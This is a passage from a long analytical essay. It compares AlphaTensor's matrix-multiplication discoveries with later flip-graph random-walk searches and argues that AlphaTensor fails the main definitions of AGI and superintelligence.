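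More than 95 per cent of the walks got from 27 multiplications down to 23, Laderman's record, within ten million steps. None reached 22, which now seems to be impossible in characteristic 2. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) cites a recent proof that 23 is the minimum there. If so, 23 is also the minimum for schemes with whole-number coefficients. If fractions are allowed, the minimum could still be 21 or 22.

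For larger matrices the program keeps a pool of schemes. It starts walks of up to a million steps from randomly chosen members until it has collected 20,000 schemes with one multiplication fewer, and these become the next pool. Starting from the textbook method alone, Kauers and Moosbauer matched or beat the best known count at every size up to 5 × 5 by 5 × 5, except for 5 × 5 itself in characteristic 2, where they got stuck at 97 multiplications. Starting from AlphaTensor's scheme with 96, they reached 95 within seconds.

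This procedure involves no learning. The program has no neural network, no training examples and no estimate of how promising a scheme is. It chooses the millionth flip in a walk the same way it chose the first. The pool does favour schemes that have already had a multiplication removed, but this only saves progress.

The walk's designers gave it one large advantage over AlphaTensor. Every point of the flip graph is a correct scheme, so the walk always has a correct scheme even when it fails to find a better one. In TensorGame, most sequences of moves lead to no scheme at all.

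### What the walks cost

Kauers and Moosbauer's program, written in C, could take 100 million steps within minutes and needed almost no memory. Later programs are much faster. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) ran theirs ten times on a single Nvidia H200 graphics processor, starting from the textbook method for 4 × 4 matrices. All ten runs reached 47 multiplications, in 78 seconds on average. Adding a kind of move that looks for savings among up to five terms at once cut the average to 40 seconds. AlphaTensor's actors had used about 31 years of processor time in one training run.

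That comparison somewhat favors the random walk. The H200 is a much newer chip than the ones AlphaTensor ran on, and the 78 seconds do not include the work of tuning the program. Ordinary processors are also much slower. Medley and colleagues estimate that about 88 rented processor cores running an updated version of Kauers and Moosbauer's program, at the same hourly cost as the H200, would get only to about 52 multiplications in five minutes. The walk also makes up for its lack of judgement with an enormous number of quick moves, roughly 100 billion in 78 seconds at about 1.25 billion a second. Still, the difference in cost is so large that none of these corrections comes close to closing it.

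### Passing AlphaTensor

The 47-multiplication schemes found by random walks, like AlphaTensor's, work only in characteristic 2. Kauers and Moosbauer collected more than 100,000 of them and could not lift any, even to arithmetic modulo 4. They could not lift their 95-multiplication schemes for 5 × 5 matrices either. But they did lift one with 97 multiplications to ordinary arithmetic, beating the old record of 98, which AlphaTensor had only equalled. For multiplying 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 matrices, they reduced AlphaTensor's 63 multiplications to 60 in characteristic 2 and 62 in ordinary arithmetic.

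Random walks can also get trapped. In Laderman's scheme, for example, no two terms share a list, so no flip is possible. Yamato Arai, Yuma Ichikawa and Koji Hukushima therefore added a move that replaces two terms with three, which temporarily lengthens the scheme but makes new flips possible. They also changed the starting point, as *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) recounts. They began with 2 × 2 matrices, let the walk find a scheme with seven multiplications, added a column by the textbook method, let the walk improve the result, and continued this way up to 5 × 5. They reached 94 multiplications in characteristic 2 without using AlphaTensor's scheme, and with much less computing than a search from the 5 × 5 textbook method.

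The largest step came from symmetry. If the entries of the product are written in transposed order, moving each term's first list to second place, its second to third and its third to first leaves Strassen's scheme unchanged. One of the seven terms stays the same, and the other six form two groups of three that change places within the group. Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, restricted the walk to schemes with this kind of symmetry. Every flip then applies to three terms at once, or to six if a second symmetry is also required, and the graph becomes far smaller. With both symmetries, the search for 2 × 2 matrices starts from a scheme with 13 terms, five more than the textbook method. A single flip, made on all the matching terms together, allows six pairs to merge, leaving the seven terms of Strassen's scheme.

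For 5 × 5 matrices, their program found a scheme with 93 multiplications within a few minutes on a laptop. For 6 × 6, it found one with 153, down from the previous record of 160, in about half an hour on a machine with 160 processor cores. Both schemes work in any arithmetic, because every scheme found this way could be lifted to whole numbers, which had been far from usual. Using one fewer multiplication for 6 × 6, or two fewer for 5 × 5, would beat Strassen's exponent.

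Moosbauer and Poole describe their search for good starting points as mostly trial and error, but the 6 × 6 result also required some human observation. Their first symmetric searches got no lower than 157 multiplications. They noticed that many of the schemes contained the same six unusually simple terms, and worked out how to replace these six and one other with three. This reduced the count to 153 and gave them a starting point from which the program could reach 153 by itself.

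The lowest known counts for square matrices have changed as follows since AlphaTensor's publication:

| Size | Arithmetic | October 2022, with AlphaTensor | End of 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | characteristic 2 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 | ordinary | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| 5 × 5 | characteristic 2 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| 5 × 5 | ordinary | 98 | 97 | 93 |
| 6 × 6 | ordinary | 160 | 160 | 153 |

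AlphaTensor's 47 is still the record, although random walks now reach it routinely. Flip graphs produced every other improvement in the table except the 48 for 4 × 4 matrices, which needs division by 2 and came from other methods. Medley and colleagues also reduced the number of multiplications for 7 × 7 matrices in characteristic 2 from 248 to 245, with a program that ran unattended and kept restarting from the best schemes it had found.

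AlphaTensor's records for rectangular matrices have lasted better. In ordinary arithmetic, the random walks of 2022 matched its counts of 47 multiplications for 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 and 76 for 4 × 5 by 5 × 5, but did not beat them. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* credits AlphaTensor's paper for the scheme with 76. Arai and his colleagues have since improved on the 76, at least in characteristic 2. Kauers and Moosbauer had already passed AlphaTensor at 4 × 4 by 4 × 5, and AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, has lowered the count in ordinary arithmetic again.

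### Other sizes and other products

Kauers and Wood connected the flip graphs for different matrix sizes by adding links that append or delete a row or column, and improved the record for about thirty sizes. They found that starting from a scheme with fewer multiplications does not always give a better result. For 3 × 4 by 4 × 6 matrices, walks that started with 58 multiplications ended at 56, while walks that started with 60, from a different combination of smaller schemes, ended at 54.

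Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search*, applied flip graph search to matrices with a special structure, such as symmetric or triangular ones, and improved on several of AlphaTensor's algorithms. For example, AlphaTensor's algorithm multiplies a 3 × 3 skew-symmetric matrix by a vector in five multiplications. Using it on each column of a general 3 × 3 matrix takes 15 multiplications, while the new algorithm handles the three columns together and takes 14.

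The scheme requires dividing by 2, which is impossible in characteristic 2, where 2 equals zero. Khoruzhii and colleagues therefore ran the walk modulo 3, where 2 × 2 = 1 and so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 2, and then lifted the result to fractions. The improvement is limited. For 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 matrices, their search only matched the 36 and 70 multiplications that AlphaTensor's rule gives, and the rule itself, which is for multiplying a matrix by a single vector, has not been beaten.

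The breadth of their search is perhaps more informative than the 14. They covered 15 kinds of product, each at four sizes, and made recursive multiplication more efficient for 13 of them, using about 1,000 days of processor-core time. AlphaTensor's developers had said that its use on several kinds of problem showed its flexibility. Random walks are flexible in the same sense, because the flip identity holds for any tensor.

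### Learned and unlearned search

A random walk with no training also reached 47 multiplications. Nobody can tell from a 47-multiplication scheme whether a trained network or a random walk produced it, so the result alone does not prove that a capable mind found it. AlphaTensor's network had still learned something, since the program did much worse without its training. But an argument for AlphaTensor's intelligence has to rest on how it found the schemes rather than on the schemes themselves.

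The random searches also relied on human intelligence, because expert mathematicians chose the space they explored. Kauers and Moosbauer had to devise the flip graph, and Moosbauer and Poole had to see that symmetry would help and where to begin. A good choice of moves turned out to be an adequate substitute for AlphaTensor's learning.

AlphaTensor deserves credit for coming first, especially because the flip identity is elementary and the walk needs no special hardware, so people could probably have found the 47-multiplication algorithm this way earlier. But coming first shows only that AlphaTensor searched better than the programs available in 2021, which is far from general ability.

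The 95-multiplication scheme gives the defender a better argument, because it was derived from AlphaTensor's 96. In October 2022 AlphaTensor had reached a region of the 5 × 5 graph that walks from the textbook method could not reach. This advantage was temporary, because neither the 94 nor the 93 depended on AlphaTensor. The 94 came from walks that began with 2 × 2 matrices, and the 93 came from a symmetric starting point that people had constructed. The route to 94 also bears on the evidence for transfer. AlphaTensor needed training on other sizes to find its 47, but walks that build on smaller schemes also benefit from other sizes, and they have no network that could store general knowledge.

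Knowing that 47 was possible may also have guided the search. The flips are random whatever the target, but people decide how long to run a program, and the version with a pool takes a target count as an input. Before AlphaTensor, a researcher whose walks had stopped at 49 might well have taken that for the limit and moved on. But such knowledge cannot explain the result for 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 matrices. AlphaTensor had reached 63, and the same program, starting from the textbook method, got down to 60, which no one had hinted was possible.

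Random search has not found every known scheme. Khoruzhii and colleagues searched for 4 × 4 schemes modulo 3, where a scheme that needs halves can exist, but their walks stopped at 49 multiplications and did not recover the 48-multiplication scheme known in ordinary arithmetic. They suggest using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaTensor, to train a program to choose the flips. Such a program would still search only correct schemes, but it would also learn where to look.

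## What the definitions of 2022 say about AlphaTensor

Researchers had been defining general and superhuman machine intelligence for decades before AlphaTensor was published in October 2022. Several had a similar system in mind, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. The definitions measure different things, from economic value to the speed of learning, and AlphaTensor does badly under all of them.

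### Where the term AGI came from

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term AGI as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue. Around 2000, some researchers felt that their colleagues were training computers to master single tasks and had lost sight of the field's original goal, a broadly capable machine. The term was meant to revive that goal.

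The term "artificial general intelligence" came out of a search for a book title in about 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using the existing term "strong AI". Its opposite would be "weak AI", which would be an odd description of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

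Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) quotes his definition, which covers systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. AlphaTensor had no general knowledge, and it could have been used in such operations only for matrix multiplication.

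The book's opening chapter comes even closer to AlphaTensor's case. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, give examples of narrow AI that include chess, medical diagnosis, algebraic calculation and mathematical theorem-proving. The people who popularised the term AGI had therefore put mathematical programs on the narrow side some twenty years before AlphaTensor. They also list five abilities that an AGI should have:

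- solving problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense that people can
- solving problems in some particular domains especially efficiently
- using the general and the specialised abilities together
- learning from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers
- getting better at new types of problems as it gains experience with them.

AlphaTensor had a specialised ability, and it learned from its own games and from prepared examples. Its transfer between matrix sizes looks a little like the last item, but a 4 × 4 tensor is hardly a new type of problem for a program that had trained on 3 × 3 ones. It had no general ability. The program took in a table of numbers and put out three lists of coefficients, so nobody could give it a different kind of problem without first turning that problem into a tensor.

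An AGI in this sense needs only about as much breadth as a person, and AlphaTensor had far less. Pennachin and Goertzel largely accept that people are specialists too. Most people, for example, estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same task concerns a familiar social situation. Goertzel adds that "general" is a problematic word, since every real system is better at some problems than at others.

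Other definitions from before October 2022 lead to the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues summarise Legg and Goertzel's usual description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Searching for short multiplication schemes is not one of those tasks, so success at it does not show that a machine can do any of them. In 2015 Murray Shanahan, a British AI researcher, added that an AGI must be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, which included understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. AlphaTensor could not have attempted even the mathematical test, because it cannot process ordinary language.

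AlphaTensor is narrow AI under all these definitions because they depend on the range of problems a system can handle, however well it handles one of them. This is unsurprising, since researchers adopted the term AGI largely to exclude programs of this sort. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was pejorative and made everyone outside the AGI camp look as if they were wasting their time. She also pointed out that work on many narrow goals, such as playing games, later helped the field advance. AlphaTensor is a good example because it descends from a game-playing program, so calling it narrow should not imply that it was unimportant.

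### Superintelligence: "all" and "virtually all"

The idea of a machine far more intelligent than any human is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) argued that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" people engage in (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Good reasoned that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

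The word "all" connects the definition to the prediction because it includes designing machines among the things the machine does well. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines might also set off the explosion. AlphaTensor does not meet even this weaker condition. Some of its schemes made matrix multiplication faster on particular chips, but it could not have designed those chips or a better AlphaTensor.

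Good also wrote that machines have the advantage in routine calculation and people in imagination. AlphaTensor arguably showed imagination, since finding a scheme that nobody had thought of in fifty years looks more like imagination than routine calculation. But showing imagination in one activity would not make it superior to people in every activity.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave what has become the standard definition in the book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows for weakness in a few domains, but a machine that excels in only one would not qualify. Bostrom also used a looser wording, which requires superiority only "across many very general cognitive domains". Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who quotes this wording in a lecture on the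 dangers of AI, explains that the definition needs "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess (Wilks, 2019). Without that requirement, a pocket calculator would be a superintelligence. AlphaTensor does not meet the looser definition either, since the multiplication of small matrices is one domain and not a very general one.

Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* calls a machine superintelligent only if it is strongly superhuman or optimal across all cognitive domains, so AlphaTensor could not qualify through matrix multiplication alone. The article also grades performance within a single domain. A machine is optimal if nothing could do better, strongly superhuman if it beats all humans by a significant margin, weakly superhuman if it beats the best humans most of the time, and par-human if it does about as well as most people. AlphaTensor's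 grade depends on the size of the matrices. It was optimal for 2 × 2, superhuman by a small margin for 4 × 4 in characteristic 2, and level with the existing record for 5 × 5 in ordinary arithmetic.

The domain also includes more than finding schemes. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked chess position in which White has extra pieces but cannot use them. A human player sees that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any person, relies on deep search and rates White as clearly winning. AlphaTensor had similar gaps. For example, people found the general rule for skew-symmetric matrices. A mathematician who could find schemes but could neither state a general rule nor prove a lower bound would not dominate the subject. AlphaTensor was therefore superhuman, for a while, at part of one domain, which does not meet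 definitions of superintelligence that use the words "all" or "virtually all".

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition was current and influential in 2022, though heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company has since published principles with less emphasis on AGI.

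The Charter's definition concerns the share of valuable work at which a system beats people. AlphaTensor's algorithms could be worth a great deal of money, because neural networks spend much of their running time multiplying matrices and a small saving would be repeated in data centres all over the world. AlphaTensor's developers reported speeds 10–20 per cent above the standard routine on two kinds of chip. But finding such algorithms counts as only one piece of work under the definition, however valuable the results. The definition doesn't specify whether to measure the share of work in wages, hours or kinds of job, which could matter for a system that did half of all office work. AlphaTensor's share is negligible on any of these measures, since very few people have ever earned a living by looking for short multiplication schemes.

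AlphaTensor is also hard to describe as "highly autonomous". It chose its own moves, but its developers chose the problem, set it up and followed up the results. A system that took over a researcher's work in this field would also have to do those things.

Correcting the weaknesses in the Charter's definition would not make AlphaTensor meet it. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. Pure mathematics is perhaps another case, since a machine that settled one deep conjecture after another might have little economic effect. A defender of AlphaTensor could therefore complain that the Charter undervalues what the program is good at. But even if mathematics were given its full weight, AlphaTensor would not meet the Charter's requirement of "most" work, because it can do no other human work and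 almost no other mathematics.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

"Most" and "virtually all" are vague. Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Australian National University, tried to replace such words with a number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal idea they found in many earlier definitions, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

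In their framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Chess and TensorGame also fit this framework, as does almost any other task with a measurable result.

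The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

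Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. The weighting rewards agents that generally bet on simple patterns.

A toy world with only four environments shows what the formula does. Suppose a specialist earns the full reward of 1 in environment D and nothing anywhere else, while a generalist earns 0.6 everywhere:

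| Environment | Length of description | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 1 | 0.125 | 0.6 |

The generalist does worse than the specialist in D, yet its total score is nearly five times as high. If the specialist is perfect in A instead of D, its score rises to 0.5 because A is simpler, although it still masters only one environment. It can even win if B, C and D take 4, 5 and 6 bits to describe. Their weights then fall to about 0.063, 0.031 and 0.016, and the generalist's total drops to 0.6 × 0.609, or about 0.37, while the specialist in A keeps its 0.5. In general, a specialist beats this generalist whenever its one environment carries more than 60 per cent of the total weight. The formula can therefore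 give a specialist a high score if its speciality is simple enough.

TensorGame is far too complex to have a significant weight. Its rules are shorter than those of chess, but a program that describes them still has to build the tensor, perform the subtraction and keep the score. If that program fit into 200 bits, which is probably optimistic, the weight would be about 6 × 10^−61. Counting every matrix size and both kinds of arithmetic as separate environments would multiply this by a few dozen, and the total would still be negligible.

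Legg and Hutter applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue and concluded that its universal intelligence would be "very low", lower than that of a crude learning program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. This program does badly in most environments, but it gains a little reward in a great many of them. AlphaTensor should rank below such programs too. One of Legg and Hutter's simplest environments rewards the agent for alternating between two actions, "up" and "down". A program with a table that covers the last two steps soon learns to do this, but AlphaTensor has no way to act in that environment.

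A defender could reply that we should assess the whole training procedure rather than the trained network, because the procedure can learn new games. That would raise the score, but perhaps not by much. To simulate the consequences of each move, AlphaTensor's tree search needs the exact rules of the game, which people supplied in advance. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework has to learn how its environment works from observations and rewards alone.

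Nobody can compute the formula's K exactly, so the score is a definition and not a practical test. K also depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter argue that K differs between two reasonable languages by only a small constant, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and a language with TensorGame built in as a single command would give AlphaTensor an excellent score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Even without Occam's razor, AlphaTensor gets a low score under any weighting spread over many different environments, because it is a specialist. It would get a high score only if someone concentrated the weight on its own task.

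Legg and Hutter set no score at which a machine becomes an AGI, and they are not even sure that a human would do much better than some learning algorithms. Their formula also doesn't compare agents with people. An agent that finds a 47-multiplication scheme earns slightly more reward than one that finds a 49-multiplication scheme, but it earns nothing extra for finding the scheme before any human did or for being better than every mathematician.

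### Chollet: skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much it practised and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise the same amount on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilful is the more intelligent. The definitions so far all add up performance in some way, which Chollet argues is the wrong thing to add up.

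Chollet takes this approach because developers can raise a program's skill at a task without making it more intelligent. They can build in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls priors, or supply ever more training data. Chollet's example is a program that stores an enormous number of game situations with a good response to each, and answers a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. Given enough data, it could master any video game while understanding almost nothing. Chollet concludes that skill at a task can prove intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire many different kinds of skills.

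We think a chess champion is intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with a general ability that they could have used to learn many other things. This inference is sound for people because we know how they acquire their skills, but it fails for a machine that acquires them differently. The same applies to matrix multiplication. If a person had found the 47-multiplication scheme by thought alone, we could safely infer that they were a mathematician of some talent, with the other abilities that this involves.

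By this measure, AlphaTensor seems to have used rather a lot of prior knowledge and experience to acquire its skill. The changes of basis, the reorderings and the sign flips are priors, and a good part of the skill came from them, since the program did much worse without the changes of basis. The 5 million synthetic examples count as experience, because the network practised on them, and also as priors, because people devised the method of generating them. During its week of training, the network practised on about 1.2 billion positions, counting repeats, and that amount of practice matters more here than the length of the training. Chollet treats efficiency in time, energy and computation separately, so the processor time would count in addition to the priors and experience.

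Some of this counts less against AlphaTensor than it seems to. Chollet asks for comparisons between systems with similar priors, and mathematicians who work on these schemes know the symmetries too. They also bring decades of education to the problem, which is hard to compare with a billion positions of TensorGame. AlphaTensor also found shorter schemes than any then known. Chollet's lookup program could not have done this, because none of AlphaTensor's examples was a matrix multiplication scheme, so there was no stored answer to look up.

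The transfer between sizes is again the closest thing to evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. Schemes for smaller matrices helped a new program master the 4 × 4 case quickly, so it learned more efficiently and did not just gain skill. But Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation is coping with new cases within one task or a well-defined set of tasks. Broad generalisation is handling a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation, which Chollet attributes only to humans and perhaps some other animals, extends to entirely new tasks. AlphaTensor's developers chose all the sizes beforehand, and the program searched for record-breaking schemes on the same tensors it trained on. The developers also had to rebuild parts of the system for the Fourier transform. AlphaTensor therefore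 belongs at the local end, even though its schemes were new to everyone.

Chollet complained in 2019 that AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo had found no application outside board games. AlphaTensor is such an application, so the method proved more widely useful than he had suggested. But his distinction between the process of intelligence and its product still applies, because the method's breadth came largely from people seeing that a problem in algebra could become a board game.

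Chollet also gives a reason not to be too impressed when a machine beats people at this task. Human abilities evolved for a limited range of problems. People are remarkably good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. On large problems that have little in common with navigation or other familiar activities, they are often no better than random search. Finding the rank of a tensor is such a problem. The best human record there may be easy to beat, and the success of random walks on the flip graph suggests that it was.

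*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises this approach to intelligence as too narrow. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence with a set of visual puzzles called ARC, and a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead. This is a fair objection to the test, but the case against AlphaTensor depends on the premise that intelligence lies in acquiring skills efficiently, not on the puzzles. If that premise is accepted, even an impressive record is the wrong kind of evidence.

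### A definition that AlphaTensor would meet

AlphaTensor would qualify as a superintelligence only if the definition replaced "all" or "most" with "at least one", so that it covered any system that far exceeds the best humans in some intellectual task. Deep Blue's successors and pocket calculators would also meet this definition. It resembles the 1968 definition of AI by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, which Chollet quotes. Minsky defined AI as machines that do things that would require intelligence if people did them. AlphaTensor meets that definition, which was not meant to identify general intelligence.

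A definition could exclude the calculator by requiring a discovery that no human had made before. It would then include the logic software that found new 3 × 3 schemes in 2019 and the random walks on the flip graph. If it also required the system to learn its skill, it would exclude both but still include AlphaTensor. Such a definition describes a real and interesting class of programs, those that learn to find new things in one field. But it leaves out the "general" in AGI, and whether a system learned its skill depends on how it works, so the discovery would no longer be sufficient by itself.

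A program can find the 47-multiplication scheme without general ability, and it took less than two weeks to demonstrate this. That counts against the remaining argument, which keeps breadth in the definition and claims that no system could succeed at this one task without it. Researchers once believed the same about chess. Chollet recalls that in the 1970s many of them thought the game required the entire scope of rational thought, and that Allen Newell, a pioneer of the field, listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities it involves. People do use those abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue won without most of them, 24 years after Newell's paper.

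## The arguments that AlphaTensor was a sign of general intelligence

Someone may accept that AlphaTensor fails every definition of AGI and superintelligence from 2022 and still suspect that it was a sign of either. A program that finds algorithms mathematicians had missed for fifty years might have some general intelligence, or might at least mean that general intelligence is close. This suspicion does not depend on any definition, so it needs a separate answer.

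### What people said in October 2022

DeepMind did not claim to have built an AGI, and neither the paper nor the announcement mentions general intelligence. Their boldest language is about intuition. In the announcement, Fawzi and colleagues call the discovery of algorithms an example of "the amazing reasoning abilities of the human mind", and later write that AlphaTensor ended up "surpassing the realm of human intuition". Together, the two phrases could easily lead a reader to conclude that the program reasons better than people do. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, encouraged this reading at a press briefing where, VentureBeat reported, he was excited to see AI go beyond what human scientists had managed in 50 years.

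Nature's press release, which Nature Asia carried, described the new algorithms as "faster than any previous human and computer-designed algorithms", although this is true only for some matrix sizes. Communications of the ACM wrote that DeepMind had "rocked the data science world" and quoted Victor Pan, a pioneer of fast matrix multiplication, who saw the work as extending the "explosive progress" of reinforcement learning.

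Other specialists were less impressed. Virginia Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine that this was not a case of "Oh, the computers beat the humans". Computational Complexity's *Alpha Tensor* (2022), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, is more enthusiastic, though mainly about "the algorithm to find the algorithm". It predicts that theorists will keep their jobs for some time, because most new algorithms come from new approaches rather than the kind of decomposition AlphaTensor searches for. In *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, one reader wrote that the result made game-playing AI seem less magical, since it turned out to be doing "a complicated structured search".

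People seem to have claimed that AlphaTensor was itself an AGI or a superintelligence only in informal conversation. The closest published reaction is TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaTensor* (2022), which remarks that DeepMind seems "at first glance" to have built a system general enough for a wide range of unrelated problems. The article adds that one could take an "ominous view" of AI systems creating better AI systems. It then argues against the first impression, because people had found and framed the problem. But these remarks could be developed into a serious case based on the novelty of the discovery, the method behind it, the transfer between matrix sizes and the prospect of self-improvement.

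### A discovery that no human had made

The argument from novelty is strongest when it includes the problem's history. Mathematicians had known since 1969 that a shorter 4 × 4 scheme would be worth having, but nobody had found one, even in characteristic 2, so AlphaTensor could not have copied the answer. It therefore apparently had more of whatever ability the discovery takes than all the people who had worked on the problem.

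But a computer can easily produce something new to humanity. If it multiplies two random 20-digit numbers, the product is almost certainly one that no person has ever seen. Chess engines find moves that no grandmaster would. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage in which Nick Bostrom lists calculators, chess programs and bat sonar as examples of superhuman performance in narrow domains.

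A defender could reply that mathematicians wanted better schemes, whereas nobody was waiting for the product of those two numbers. That is a fair distinction, but earlier software also produced results that mathematicians wanted. The logic programs of 2019 found more than 13,000 new schemes for 3 × 3 matrices, and nobody took those programs for general intelligences. Some of AlphaTensor's schemes were better in that they set records, but a record is a matter of degree and depends on how hard others have tried.

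Mathematicians had not tried very hard to find the improvements that AlphaTensor found. *Some thought on AlphaTensor* (2022), a blog post from the month of the announcement, suggests that they probably came in cases few people had worked on. Manuel Kauers confirmed this for the most famous case, telling Quanta Magazine that he and Jakob Moosbauer had not searched for 4 × 4 schemes because they believed nobody could beat Strassen's method applied twice. Had someone told them there was something to find, he said, "we could have done that earlier". Strassen's method therefore went unbeaten for fifty years partly because people assumed it could not be beaten, as well as because the problem was hard. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the result to the first mile run in under four minutes, after which many runners managed it. On this comparison, AlphaTensor deserves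 credit for showing that an improvement was possible, but being first does not mean it had a different kind of ability from those who followed.

It is also unclear whom AlphaTensor beat. By 2022, researchers in this field had been using computer searches for decades, so the contest was between groups of people who all had programs. Kauers and Moosbauer also used a computer to find the 95-multiplication scheme that set the next record, although the title of Mackenzie's *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better* (2023) credits that record to humans.

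AlphaTensor's schemes were new solutions of a kind that people already understood, and a new kind of idea would be stronger evidence of general intelligence. DeepMind's announcement lists Strassen's algorithm among those that AlphaTensor rediscovered, but the program rediscovered only the seven products. Strassen had also asked whether eight multiplications were necessary, and had seen that a saving on 2 × 2 matrices carries over, by recursion, to matrices of any size. AlphaTensor's designers built the question into the game's scoring and applied the recursion themselves. Kauers drew a similar distinction. He said that the search for schemes is a combinatorial problem, for which computers are well suited, but that if machine learning found a qualitatively new algorithmic idea, "this would then be a game changer".

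### One method for Go and for algebra

Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaTensor's developers, told the press briefing that it was "the same algorithm that learned how to play chess". Go and algebra seem to have little in common, so a method that succeeds at both seems to have some generality. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post said this was why deep learning causes excitement and fear, since in principle it can work on many problems "without human intervention/creativity". If that were right, building a general intelligence might take little more than applying the same method to enough problems.

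Hubert added that the developers had to extend the algorithm, though many of its components stayed the same. The shared core is the loop in which a network guides a tree search and then learns from the search's results. These are the main differences:

| | AlphaZero | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | its own games | its own games and 5 million prepared examples |
| Moves considered at a position | all legal moves | 32 that the network proposes |
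| Value of a position | average expected result | average of the optimistic estimates |
| Starting position | the same in every game | any of about 100,000 equivalent versions |
| Network | built for flat boards | built for three-dimensional tables |

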